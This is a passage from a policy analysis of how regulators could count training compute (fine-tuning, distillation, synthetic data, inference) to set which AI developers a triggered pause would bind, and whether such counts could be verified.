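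This limit would cover a modification like R1's but miss one like o1's. The calculation describes the effect of more ordinary training, but reinforcement learning can add more ability per operation. Pistillo and Villalobos cite research in which 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute drastically improved a model on later tasks.

California's vetoed SB 1047 set an absolute threshold instead. A model fine-tuned from a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold is close to the European one-third for an original model trained with 10^26 operations but only 3 percent for one trained with 10^27, so an absolute test becomes stricter than the European one as models grow. F's 0.2 units would be far below the threshold in either case.

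### Distillation and synthetic data

F inherits a model's weights, whereas D was trained on a stronger model's answers. D's own training took 1.5 units of compute, and the question is whether to add the compute used to generate those answers, the compute used to train the stronger model, or both.

Suppose the teacher has 10^12 active parameters and generated 10^12 tokens for D. At two operations per parameter per token, generating them took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 0.2 units. If training the teacher took 6 units, D's total could be 1.5 units without counting the teacher, 1.7 counting the tokens it generated, or 7.7 counting its training as well.

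Under the European Commission's guidelines, it would be 1.7. Developers must count the compute that generated synthetic data (training data written by a model) unless the data are publicly accessible. This includes discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 answers and keeps the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. Developers need not count the compute used to train the teacher, even when the teacher is their own model.

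The exception for public data exists because a developer may not be able to tell model-written text from other text on the internet. But it would also let a developer have its largest model write a dataset, publish it, and then train a smaller model on it without counting the compute used to write it. Casper and colleagues, who would exempt free and open resources in general, suggest that regulators still count anything the developer itself released in about the previous six months. This rule would also stop a developer from publishing a half-trained model and then leaving the compute already used to train it out of the count.

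Casper and colleagues also want the teacher's training to count, and they call its omission the "distillation loophole". Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which was trained partly on the outputs of R1. V3's widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of R1. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so presumably an early version of R1 taught a late stage of V3. A regulator that added V3's full total to R1's, and then R1's to V3's, would count the same pretraining several times.

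New York's original law covered any model that a developer made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model, provided the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). The definition required the smaller model to have similar or equivalent capabilities, so it would not have covered a developer that took only a few examples from a strong model. According to Cooley, the March 2026 amendments removed this rule. California and Illinois have no equivalent rule, although Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher model's compute.

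The strongest reason to leave out the teacher's training is that one teacher can have thousands of students. If each student inherits all 6 units, a company that fine-tunes a small model on some of the teacher's answers has a total above A's, and a pause would bind it. Dividing the teacher's compute among the students would be worse, because each student's total would shrink as the number of students grew, even though they stayed just as capable.

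All the compute used to generate a synthetic dataset should count toward each student model trained on the full dataset, because a compute band uses training compute as a sign of what a model can do. Dividing that compute among the students makes sense when the aim is to measure resources. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), which measured the energy that distillation uses, treats the energy the teacher uses to generate data as nearly fixed and shared among the students. In its tests, between about 6 and 23 training runs had to share one synthetic dataset before distillation used less energy than ordinary fine-tuning.

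Pistillo and Villalobos offer two fixes. A rule could cover every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, even if the teacher was never released. Or it could apply a threshold ten times lower to models made by reusing existing ones, which would be 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

The tenfold figure is generous. It comes partly from comparisons of model size, such as a student 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. In the paper's chart of performance against compute, the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60 percent less training compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. A pause that A triggers with a width of 3 has a floor of 2 units. For distilled models, that floor would fall to 0.2 units with a tenfold reduction or 0.8 with a 2.5-fold one. The choice makes no difference for D, whose 1.5 units are above both floors.

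The lower threshold is easier to apply because the regulator only has to know that distillation took place, not the teacher's total, which may be another company's secret. If the test is based on a developer's largest model, a developer that trained an unreleased teacher in-house is already bound by the teacher's own total. The lower threshold therefore matters mainly for companies like D, if their teachers belong to someone else.

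### Model expansion and heavier use

Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a finished model and training the enlarged version, which learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of training compute. They found it unclear whether the 2023 executive order counted the original training along with the expansion. The AI Act probably does, because it uses the word "cumulative". Neither text accounted for the saving. They propose a lower threshold for expanded models of 5 × 10^25 operations in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 for a more cautious rule.

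An ancestry rule already counts the original training, so the only thing left to account for is the compute that expansion saves. A band wide enough to allow for better algorithms already partly accounts for that saving. A special discount for expansion could count the same improvement twice, and regulators would then have to consider a discount for every other technique that reduces training compute.

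The remaining gap is the compute that a developer uses after training. A model can often do better by generating many answers to a question and picking the best, or by working on the question longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that spending 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can replace about 100 times as much training. The benefit usually levels off past that point, except in mathematics and coding. The thresholds they examined ignore this compute, so a developer could train a smaller model and make up the difference when people use it.

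Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra computation used on each request into an equivalent amount of training. A model trained with 10^24 operations normally needs about 10^11 per request. If its developer used 1,000 times as many, the rule would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 operations. They expect enforcement to be difficult, especially in mathematics and coding, where extra computation per request can replace even more training and the regulator would have to watch hundreds of much smaller models. They also doubt that many developers would use the loophole, since it makes every request more expensive.

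For a triggered pause, the conversion would make a developer's total depend on settings it can change in a minute. It would be better to account for heavy use in the danger test, where evaluators can let a model use as much compute as a determined user would.

### The rules applied to F and D

The next table assumes that A triggers the pause and built its model without inherited weights or a teacher, so T is 6 units under every rule. The floor is 2 units at a width of 3 and 0.6 units at a width of 10.

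| What counts | F's total | D's total | Bound with a width of 3 | Bound with a width of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own training only | 0.2 | 1.5 | Neither | D |
| Own training, inherited weights and data generation | 4.2 | 1.7 | F | Both |
| All of these and the teacher's training | 4.2 | 7.7 | Both | Both |

The middle row follows the European counting rule. Adding the European one-third test would release F at either width, because its own work is only 5 percent of the original. Whether F should be released depends on what it used its 0.2 units for. That is 2 × 10^24 operations, several times what Meta used for one of the main post-training stages of Llama 3.1, and enough for a lot of reinforcement learning. To cover companies like F but not every hobbyist, a regulator could count inherited compute for any developer whose own added training exceeds a modest fixed amount, such as 10^24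 operations.

The counting rule matters even more when F or D is the developer whose model fails the test. If only F's own 0.2 units count, a width of 10 puts the floor at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, just twice the level at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, so the pause would bind developers far behind the frontier. If inherited compute also counts, T is 4.2 units and the floor is 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

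D's case is less clear. With a width of 3, counting the teacher raises T from 1.5 to 7.7 units and the floor from 0.5 to about 2.6. That exempts many smaller companies, but D has shown that 1.5 units and access to a strong teacher are enough to produce the dangerous ability. If anyone can buy such a teacher's answers, companies with 1.5 units could do the same, and the higher floor would wrongly exempt them. The higher floor would be easier to defend if the pause also stopped the teacher's owner from selling answers for training.

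## Whether similar training compute means similar capability

Suppose a regulator has settled every counting question and holds an accurate total for each developer. The totals help only if they track what the models can do. The case that they do rests on three claims:

1. More training compute gives a more capable model.
2. At a given date, developers with similar training compute have similarly capable models.
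3. A developer far below the band floor cannot soon build a model that crosses the danger threshold.

More training compute can improve every company's models even when companies differ widely in how much they need to reach the same capability. Most of the 2026 evidence that raises problems for a compute test concerns those differences.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. It correlates with capability and risk, developers can quantify it early, and outsiders can in principle verify the figure.

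Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a newsletter article from late 2024, argues that without some cutoff, a government would have to demand dangerous-capability tests of every new model. Many startups, unlike large companies, couldn't afford the tests, and thousands of tests would be run on models that nobody expects to be dangerous. A regulator can't use the number of users or a model's effects on the world instead of compute, because those become visible only after release. The article also argues that secret training runs are very unlikely, since a developer would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it.

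The article's empirical evidence is dated because it comes from models released before OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning models that followed it. The article described GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 as a "wave" of roughly equal models trained with similar compute. Published estimates fit that description fairly well. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) cites 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, and the standard formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1. A band of width 3 around either model would have included the other.

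Transformer proposed that regulators test every model above the cutoff and restrict only those found to be dangerous. In a triggered pause, companies stop first and take the tests later, if at all. The pause therefore relies on compute more heavily than these defenders recommend.

### More compute within one company

The best evidence that compute improves models comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss changes with the size of its training. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. (Perplexity, a common term in recent discussion, expresses the same quantity on a different scale.) Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the relationship as a power law. In its simplest form, where C is compute and α is a small constant,

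loss ∝ C^(−α)

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a 15 percent limit for fine-tuning, and the scaling research behind it implies an α of about 0.15. Tripling compute would then lower loss by about 15 percent, and a tenfold increase would lower it by about 29 percent. Two developers with the same methods and data, and with compute totals within a factor of 3, should therefore get fairly similar base models. In practice, developers' methods and data differ and change quickly.

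*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives OpenAI's own record of loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the record for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

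Steady growth in compute can't produce that change. Under a power law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, loss falls by the same percentage every year, so the absolute drop gets smaller each year. Either OpenAI suddenly trained with much more compute, or its methods or data got much better.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for a mixture. On this account OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of spare chips to scale up on. That would make the acceleration a one-off catch-up, which is less alarming than a permanent change of pace. For a pause rule the two readings have much the same consequence. At the new rate, nine months lower OpenAI's loss by about 0.12, more than all the years from 2022 to early 2026 did. A company's position can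 change a lot within the length of one pause.

Loss doesn't track capability very closely either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that from April 2024 the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast as before. OpenAI's loss hardly moved for most of that time. In 2026, loss fell much faster while the Epoch index and a similar one from METR stayed on their earlier trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work. It also gives METR's updated range for the speed-up in loss, which is four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend.

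OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show how far capability can diverge from training compute. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127, although their pretraining loss was nearly equal, and credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. For scale, Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, a score of 154.

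Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as the overall open-weight frontier (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, about half of recent progress would have continued even if base models had stopped improving.

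A developer that trains with more compute and keeps everything else the same still almost always gets a better model. How much better depends on which training stage it spends the extra compute on and how good its methods are.

### Similar capability from very different totals

Suppose a developer can match A's model with h times less compute than A used. Its total is then T/h, and the band binds it only if T/h is at least T/w, so h can be no larger than w. The band width is therefore the largest efficiency advantage a developer can have over the triggering model and still be bound. In the invented example, h is 1.2 for C and about 4 for D, so a width of 10 binds D but a width of 3 does not.

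Few real values of h are known because companies keep their totals secret. The most important disclosure so far came on December 4, 2026, when Sam McCandlish said that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish added that some took considerably less, and that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude.

IT之家 reports that McCandlish, discussing the figure, said many recent gains came from better algorithms instead of more compute, so compute is a poorer guide to the pace of the frontier than outsiders expected. As AI takes over more of the algorithm research, McCandlish argues, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish still considers compute important to AI development, but wants regulation to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of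 single runs. Anthropic's proposed cutoff of 10^25 fits this view, since a lower cutoff covers efficient models trained with less compute.

The statement is limited evidence because it names no models and gives no totals. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, which removes the most obvious doubt about the counting. It is still unclear how Anthropic counts discarded attempts, or compute spent on a larger model whose outputs helped train a smaller one. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, speculates that a recent model in Anthropic's Opus line may have learned partly from a larger one. Anthropic could then honestly report such a model as below 10^26 even if much of the compute behind it was counted toward another model.

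McCandlish also admits that Anthropic cannot see other developers' figures, so it believes, but cannot confirm, that it is more efficient. The disclosure helps the case for Anthropic's own draft bill. But it also gives information to competitors, and the cutoff it supports would cover more of Anthropic's models, so Anthropic seems unlikely to have invented it.

If McCandlish is right, and David Sacks is right that the leading models took about 10^27 FLOP, some Claude models would have an h above 10 relative to models they compete with. If a model of 10^27 FLOP triggered a pause with a width of 10, the floor would be 10^26 FLOP, and a company whose largest model resembled one of those Claude models could continue at the frontier.

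A band would probably still bind Anthropic, because it applies to a developer's largest model and "most" leaves room for larger ones. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Fable line being above 10^26 and, to show the effect of better methods, supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26. If so, a band with a width of 10 would bind Anthropic, but a width of 3 would put the floor at 3.3 × 10^26, just above Fable 5.0. Whether one of the three or so leading companies had to stop would then depend on a guess about one model.

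An older case points to a similar gap. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI trained o1 with about 4 × 10^25, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. If o1 had triggered a pause, a width of 10 would have put the floor at R1's estimated compute, and a width of 3 would have put it more than three times higher. DeepSeek was close behind OpenAI on only some benchmarks, so h was probably less than 10.

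The choice of benchmark matters because a danger threshold usually concerns one narrow ability, such as finding software flaws, and compute seems to track narrow abilities worst. Epoch AI found that small models trained on R1's answers needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models to reach a given score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and orders of magnitude less on MATH, a set of competition problems. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters compared with R1's 37 billion active ones, scored 84 percent on MATH, where R1 scored 97, but 34 percent on GPQA, where R1 scored 72. A regulator who judged this model by general ability would consider it harmless, but if the dangerous skill were competition mathematics, the model would have most of it.

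Critics made this kind of argument before reasoning models appeared. Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the FLOP cutoffs "have no basis in outcomes or technical reality". In one of their examples, UniLSeg, a specialized model with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test of image segmentation (dividing a picture into its objects), while Google's PaliGemma, a broader model with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4. They also show that in less than a year researchers raised accuracy on an image-recognition test from 81.8 to 84.4 percent while cutting the computation by 42 percent.

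These examples don't fully support the conclusion. The first compares parameter counts, and the compute in the second is what a model uses to process one image, not what was used to train it. Legislators also wrote the compute cutoffs for general models, which are dangerous partly because they have abilities nobody trained them for. The examples do support the narrower point that a specialist can beat a larger generalist at the specialist's task. Gupta and colleagues want governments to consider the size and content of the training data as well. That would help identify a model with a narrow danger, such as one trained on a large collection of exploit code, but a regulator can't compare several companies' datasets in the first hours of a pause.

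A large compute total can also overstate a model's capability. Epoch AI thinks that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and notes that the best American and Chinese models are not always the ones with the most compute. The example of Developer B, which used 30 units and has a weaker model than A's, is therefore more realistic than it may seem. Several-fold differences in compute between equally capable models seem ordinary, and tenfold differences seem possible, so a width of 3 is too narrow for a regulator who wants to cover every developer with A's ability.

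### Computation spent when a model is used

Training totals leave out the computation a model uses to answer a question, and reasoning models use a lot of it. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) centered a case against existing rules on this point. Caputo argued that nearly every major AI law assumed ever-larger pretraining runs were the main source of new ability, and that this assumption was failing. Good training data was running short, the latest big runs had reportedly disappointed their developers, and companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. Caputo expected more companies to reach the frontier by more varied routes, so regulators could no longer rely on watching a few well-known firms.

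Nearly two years later, the forecast looks half right. Reasoning became a major source of progress, but OpenAI's loss record since February 2026 shows that pretraining still had plenty of room to improve, so a rule that ignored large training runs would now look like a mistake.

The effect on a compute band depends on who can use the extra computation. If A's model fails the danger test only when it works on each task for hours, a rival model of equal ability should fail too, given the same hours. The extra computation then makes no difference to the comparison, provided both models use it equally well. But Techkoll reports a hypothesis from METR researchers, published on December 5, that some models turn extra output into better results more effectively than others, which could explain why OpenAI's loss and the capability indexes diverged. METR presents it as a preliminary note that has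 had less review than its usual reports.

Running models for longer also helps developers far below the floor. If it can substitute for about 100 times more training compute, as Pistillo and Villalobos estimated, a developer with a hundredth of T could in principle match the everyday performance of A's model, although no sensible band would extend that low. The developer couldn't afford to do this for millions of customers, but finding a single serious flaw in software takes only a few very long attempts. The paused companies could also use their idle training chips to run their existing models for longer, unless the pause limited that too.

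### Catching up from below the floor

Epoch AI asks whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up with them. A gap of that size is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A lab with less compute has three ways to compensate.

A developer with less compute can try to invent better algorithms faster than the leaders do. Epoch AI doubts that this works, because testing ideas at scale takes a lot of compute and most major advances have come from companies with plenty of it.

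A lab behind the leaders can copy what they discover, sometimes quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a lab that knew the method on the first day would need a new training run, which Epoch AI assumes would last about three months.

It can train on the leaders' outputs, a method called distillation, which Epoch AI considers the most effective of the three. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably reduces the compute needed several-fold but not tenfold, at least for broad ability. Distillation takes little data: around 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100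 billion from Claude.

Epoch AI thinks a tenfold gap in compute is probably too large to overcome, which supports a band of width 10 better than one of width 3. But this shouldn't reassure anyone planning a long pause, because followers who can't overtake the leaders still reach the capabilities the leaders had earlier. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models' lag behind the frontier has stayed roughly constant even as the gap in training compute grew. The AI Futures Project puts China's lag at four to eight months, which is shorter than many people would want a pause to last.

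How long a band holds back outsiders can be put into a formula. If the regulator applies the floor on every day of the pause, developers outside it can't grow past T/w, and only better methods can close the gap. Let the compute needed for a given ability fall by a factor of a each year, and let h again be the developer's head start in efficiency. After m months it can match A's model with T / (h × a^(m/12)). That amount drops to the floor when

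months = 12 × log(w/h) / log a

Earlier tables used *a* = 3 as an illustration. The table also includes *a* = 10 because *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) mentions rumors of tenfold efficiency gains a year inside AI companies.

| Band width | Head start | Months if a = 3 | Months if a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None (h = 1) | 12.0 | 5.7 |
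| 3 | Same as D's (h = 4) | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | None (h = 1) | 25.2 | 12.0 |
| 10 | Same as D's (h = 4) | 10.0 | 4.8 |

The table assumes that outsiders learn new methods as fast as the industry finds them, which is pessimistic for a pause in which the leaders publish nothing. It also ignores the time a training run takes. But a cap gives companies a reason to look for ways around it. Anthropic warns, in Lorica's summary, that limits on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better ways to train. Companies just below a band floor would have the same incentives. If the faster rate is roughly right, a regulator using a width of 3 could count on perhaps half a year, and on no time at all from a developer like D.

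### Adjusting totals for efficiency

A regulator might try to correct for differences in developers' efficiency by comparing effective compute, which is each developer's total training compute multiplied by an efficiency factor. If the regulator gave D a factor of 4, D's 1.5 units would become 6, and even a narrow band would bind it.

Davidson uses made-up numbers to show how a company would naturally calculate such a factor. The company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, using better methods. From the scaling curve of the 2025 methods, it works out that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3.

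The company could also have tried the new methods at the old size. Suppose it uses them to train a model with 10^25 FLOP and finds that the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, a gain of 2.5. Both calculations are valid, but they give different results because many improvements help more in larger runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, the mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25.

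The difference between 2.5 and 3.3 matters little in research but could decide whether a developer has to pause. With a floor of 2 units, a developer with 0.7 units of raw compute would have an effective total of 1.75 by one method and 2.3 by the other, so it would have to stop only under the second. The factor also depends on the ability being measured, as the small models trained on R1's answers show. Only the company has the scaling curves. Sharing them would reveal some of its most valuable secrets, and the company could avoid the pause by making itself look less efficient than it is.

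Pachocki proposes comparing developers by loss, which avoids some of this. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. A low loss already reflects good algorithms, so two companies with equally good base models would get the same score even if one had used more compute. If every developer ran its base model on the same hidden text, a regulator could define a band by loss without asking how the models were trained.

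Companies don't yet measure loss on the same data. OpenAI and Anthropic used different data for their published curves, and METR says the two series can't be compared directly, according to Techkoll. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likes loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, and points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. In the invented example, C did only 2 units of pretraining and 3 of post-training. Its base model could easily have a worse loss than A's, so a band based on loss might release from the pause a company whose finished model is as dangerous as the one that failed.

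### Measuring the company instead of the model

Another option is to test a company's total research spending instead of its largest training run. The methods that make a model cheap to train come from experiments, and Epoch AI notes that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments. A company can therefore have modest training runs and a very large research program. If McCandlish's figures are right, Anthropic is roughly such a company. A spending test would also cover a developer that used its chips mainly to have AI search for better algorithms, which a test based on training runs would miss. Companies couldn't avoid the spending test by splitting a run in two, because that wouldn't reduce their total spending.

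Transformer argued in 2024 that a model's performance is less closely related to the money spent on it than to its training compute. That objection concerns spending on one model, so it applies only partly to a company's whole research budget. The greater problem is that a spending test could exempt followers. Suppose Anthropic's model triggered a pause that bound every company spending at least a tenth as much as Anthropic on compute. On the 2025 figures, MiniMax and Zhipu AI would both be exempt, since their combined spending was less than a tenth of Anthropic's.

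D and F would look even smaller under a spending test. D got much of its ability from a stronger model's answers and F started from another company's weights, so neither needed a large budget. B would remain bound, and so would E if making video generators is expensive. A spending test therefore works well for finding efficient leaders but poorly for finding companies that imitate them cheaply. It would make more sense to add the test to a band than to replace the band with it. A company would then have to stop if either its largest model or its research budget were large enough. The regulator would also need recent accounts, because a company's budget can multiply within a year.

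### Filtering first and testing afterwards

Capability tests can free harmless developers that a compute band binds unnecessarily, since those developers can ask for release, but the tests can't catch developers the band wrongly leaves out, because nobody tests companies outside it. A regulator who intends to test should therefore set a lower compute threshold for testing than for pausing.

Suppose A's failure stops every developer with at least T/3, or 2 units. The testing rule mentioned earlier then requires every developer with at least a tenth of that floor (T/30, or 0.2 units) to take the same danger test within a few weeks. The table counts only the compute that F spent itself.

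| Developer | Total (units of 10^25 FLOP) | On the first day | After testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Stops | Remains stopped |
| B | 30 | Stops | Released |
| C | 5 | Stops | Remains stopped |
| D | 1.5 | Continues | Stops if its near-equal model fails |
| E | 8 | Stops | Released |
| F | 0.2 | Continues | Depends on the result |

E's case should be quick, because evaluators can easily establish that a video generator doesn't write software exploits. B's case is harder. Its model is weaker than A's today, but B has five times A's compute, and better post-training could close the gap in weeks. B's release from the pause should cover only the model the evaluators tested, and B should have to be tested again before any substantial further training.

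The wider testing requirement is meant for D. D still continues for a few weeks with a model nearly as dangerous as A's, which is a real drawback, but under a plain band of width 3 it would continue for the whole pause. If D's model falls just short of the danger threshold, the regulator has to decide whether that is close enough for the pause to apply, and no compute total will settle the question. The threshold was set for a single model, and a developer just below it may need only one more improvement to reach it.

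The burden on smaller companies depends on what triggered the pause. With T at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the testing line is 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the European cutoff. If D triggered the pause, the line would be 5 × 10^23, and the list would include many companies that no AI regulator had ever contacted. A fixed minimum for testing, perhaps 10^24, would keep the list manageable, but F's own work would go unexamined whenever it fell below that minimum.

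## Whether regulators could verify the counts

On the day a pause begins, the regulator has to check the triggering model's total, T, which sets the floor, and compare each rival's total with it. It also needs some assurance that no developer has left a large run off its list, because a band can't bind a company on account of a model the regulator doesn't know about.

A finished training run leaves invoices, chip logs and saved copies of the model, so an auditor with access to them can check a declared total fairly closely. Showing that no other run exists is harder, because the auditor has to account for all the computing power that could have been used for one. The table lists the possible evidence for each check.

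| Evidence | Totals for T and for rivals | Runs left off the list | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | Yes, if honest | No | In use in the EU; a US federal version never took effect |
| Outside estimates | Within a factor of 3 at best | Only models that outsiders know about | In use by researchers |
| Cloud and chip records | Chip time, which gives a rough total | Partly | Proposed |
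| Workload logs read by an auditor | Yes, with a further step | Partly | Proposed, with partial pilots |
| Hardware or cryptographic proof | Could confirm a declared run | Could detect training on monitored chips | Experiments and designs |

### Reports from the developers

Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when a model crosses 10^25 operations, and their technical documentation must include the computational resources used in training. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand the documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information.

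To verify a compute count, a regulator needs the power to demand documents more than the power to evaluate models, because testing a finished model reveals little about how much compute was used to train it. The Commission sends its demands to the model's provider, so it would rely on that company's own records.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to carry out the reporting sections of Executive Order 14110. It would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planning for the next six months, and on very large computing clusters. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and it never took effect.

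A quarterly filing would suit a band well, since the regulator would have rivals' totals before any model failed a test. But with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, only developer B in the invented example would have reported to the bureau. If A triggered a pause with a width of 3, the floor would be 2 × 10^25, so the pause could bind developers whose totals the bureau didn't have.

*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) lists what California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish with a new frontier model, including its intended uses, languages and terms of service. The list doesn't include total training compute. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits of some AI systems, but legislators removed that provision. At the state hearing on August 10, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear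 to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, Mission Local reports.

### How good outside estimates are

Researchers already estimate training totals without the companies' help. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, describes three methods. Two calculate compute from the model's design or from chip time. When Epoch AI knows too little for either, it estimates the total from how much compute models with similar benchmark scores have needed.

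Epoch AI labels each estimate with a 90 percent range for its error. A band depends on the ratio of two totals, so the last column shows how the error grows in the ratio when both estimates have the same label, assuming the two errors are independent and each is equally likely to be high or low.

| Epoch AI's label | Range for one total | Range for the ratio of two totals |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | about 5 times either way |
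| Likely | 10 times either way | about 26 times either way |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | about 130 times either way |

The "confident" label also covers totals that companies report directly, so many figures with that label are more accurate than the table suggests. Epoch AI's example of a speculative estimate is its figure for GPT-4, which relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. A regulator couldn't apply a band of 3, or even of 10, to two models if both estimates were that uncertain.

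Epoch AI's totals also leave out fine-tuning compute, which its database records in a separate column. California's SB 53 adds that compute to the total, so a model could be below 10^26 in Epoch AI's count and above it in California's.

A more basic problem is that the benchmark method tends to overestimate the compute of efficient developers. D's model is nearly as capable as A's, so the method would put D's total near A's 6 units (a unit is 10^25 FLOP), although D used only 1.5. The pause would then bind D, which may be the right result, but the regulator would in effect be applying a capability test. Epoch AI reduces the error by comparing models of similar efficiency where it can, and recommends leaving these estimates out of any study of how benchmarks relate to compute.

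Outside estimates can rarely be checked against real totals. By October 2025, outside analysts had estimated that a few models, starting with xAI's Grok-3, were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Yet Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds when it passed in September 2025.

If Bauer-Kahan meant the compute threshold, either the estimates were too high or the legislature had information that the public lacked. But Mission Local took the remark to be about the threshold for reporting incidents, and on that reading it doesn't contradict the estimates.

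Sam McCandlish's statement that outsiders overestimate the compute behind Claude is better evidence that estimates can run high, at least for one company. The benchmark method would overestimate an efficient developer's compute, though McCandlish didn't say which estimates were wrong or by how much. Without published totals, nobody outside Anthropic can measure the error.

Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing capacity better than its training compute. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and a separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. According to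 the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's.

A developer's total computing capacity is a poor guide to how much compute it used to train any one model, though. At 40 percent utilization, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 H100s, less than 2 percent of OpenAI's estimated fleet. Knowing the fleet's size would show a regulator that OpenAI could have done such a run, but not whether it did.

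### Cloud and chip records

Epoch AI notes that cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The cloud companies therefore have their own records of how many chips each developer rented and for how long, which a regulator could compare with the developer's records. This check works less well for Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI, which mostly get their computing power from their parent companies.

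Cloud records show chip time, which a regulator must convert into operations. Without measured utilization, the estimate for a run like A's could fall anywhere in a threefold range. The cloud company may also not know which of its customer's models the chips were training.

No country seems to require these records for AI oversight. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud providers and developers both report training compute, and that an international registry track AI chips. They acknowledged that reporting could leak commercial secrets and threaten personal privacy, and suggested exempting small-scale computing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things governments could verify now or soon.

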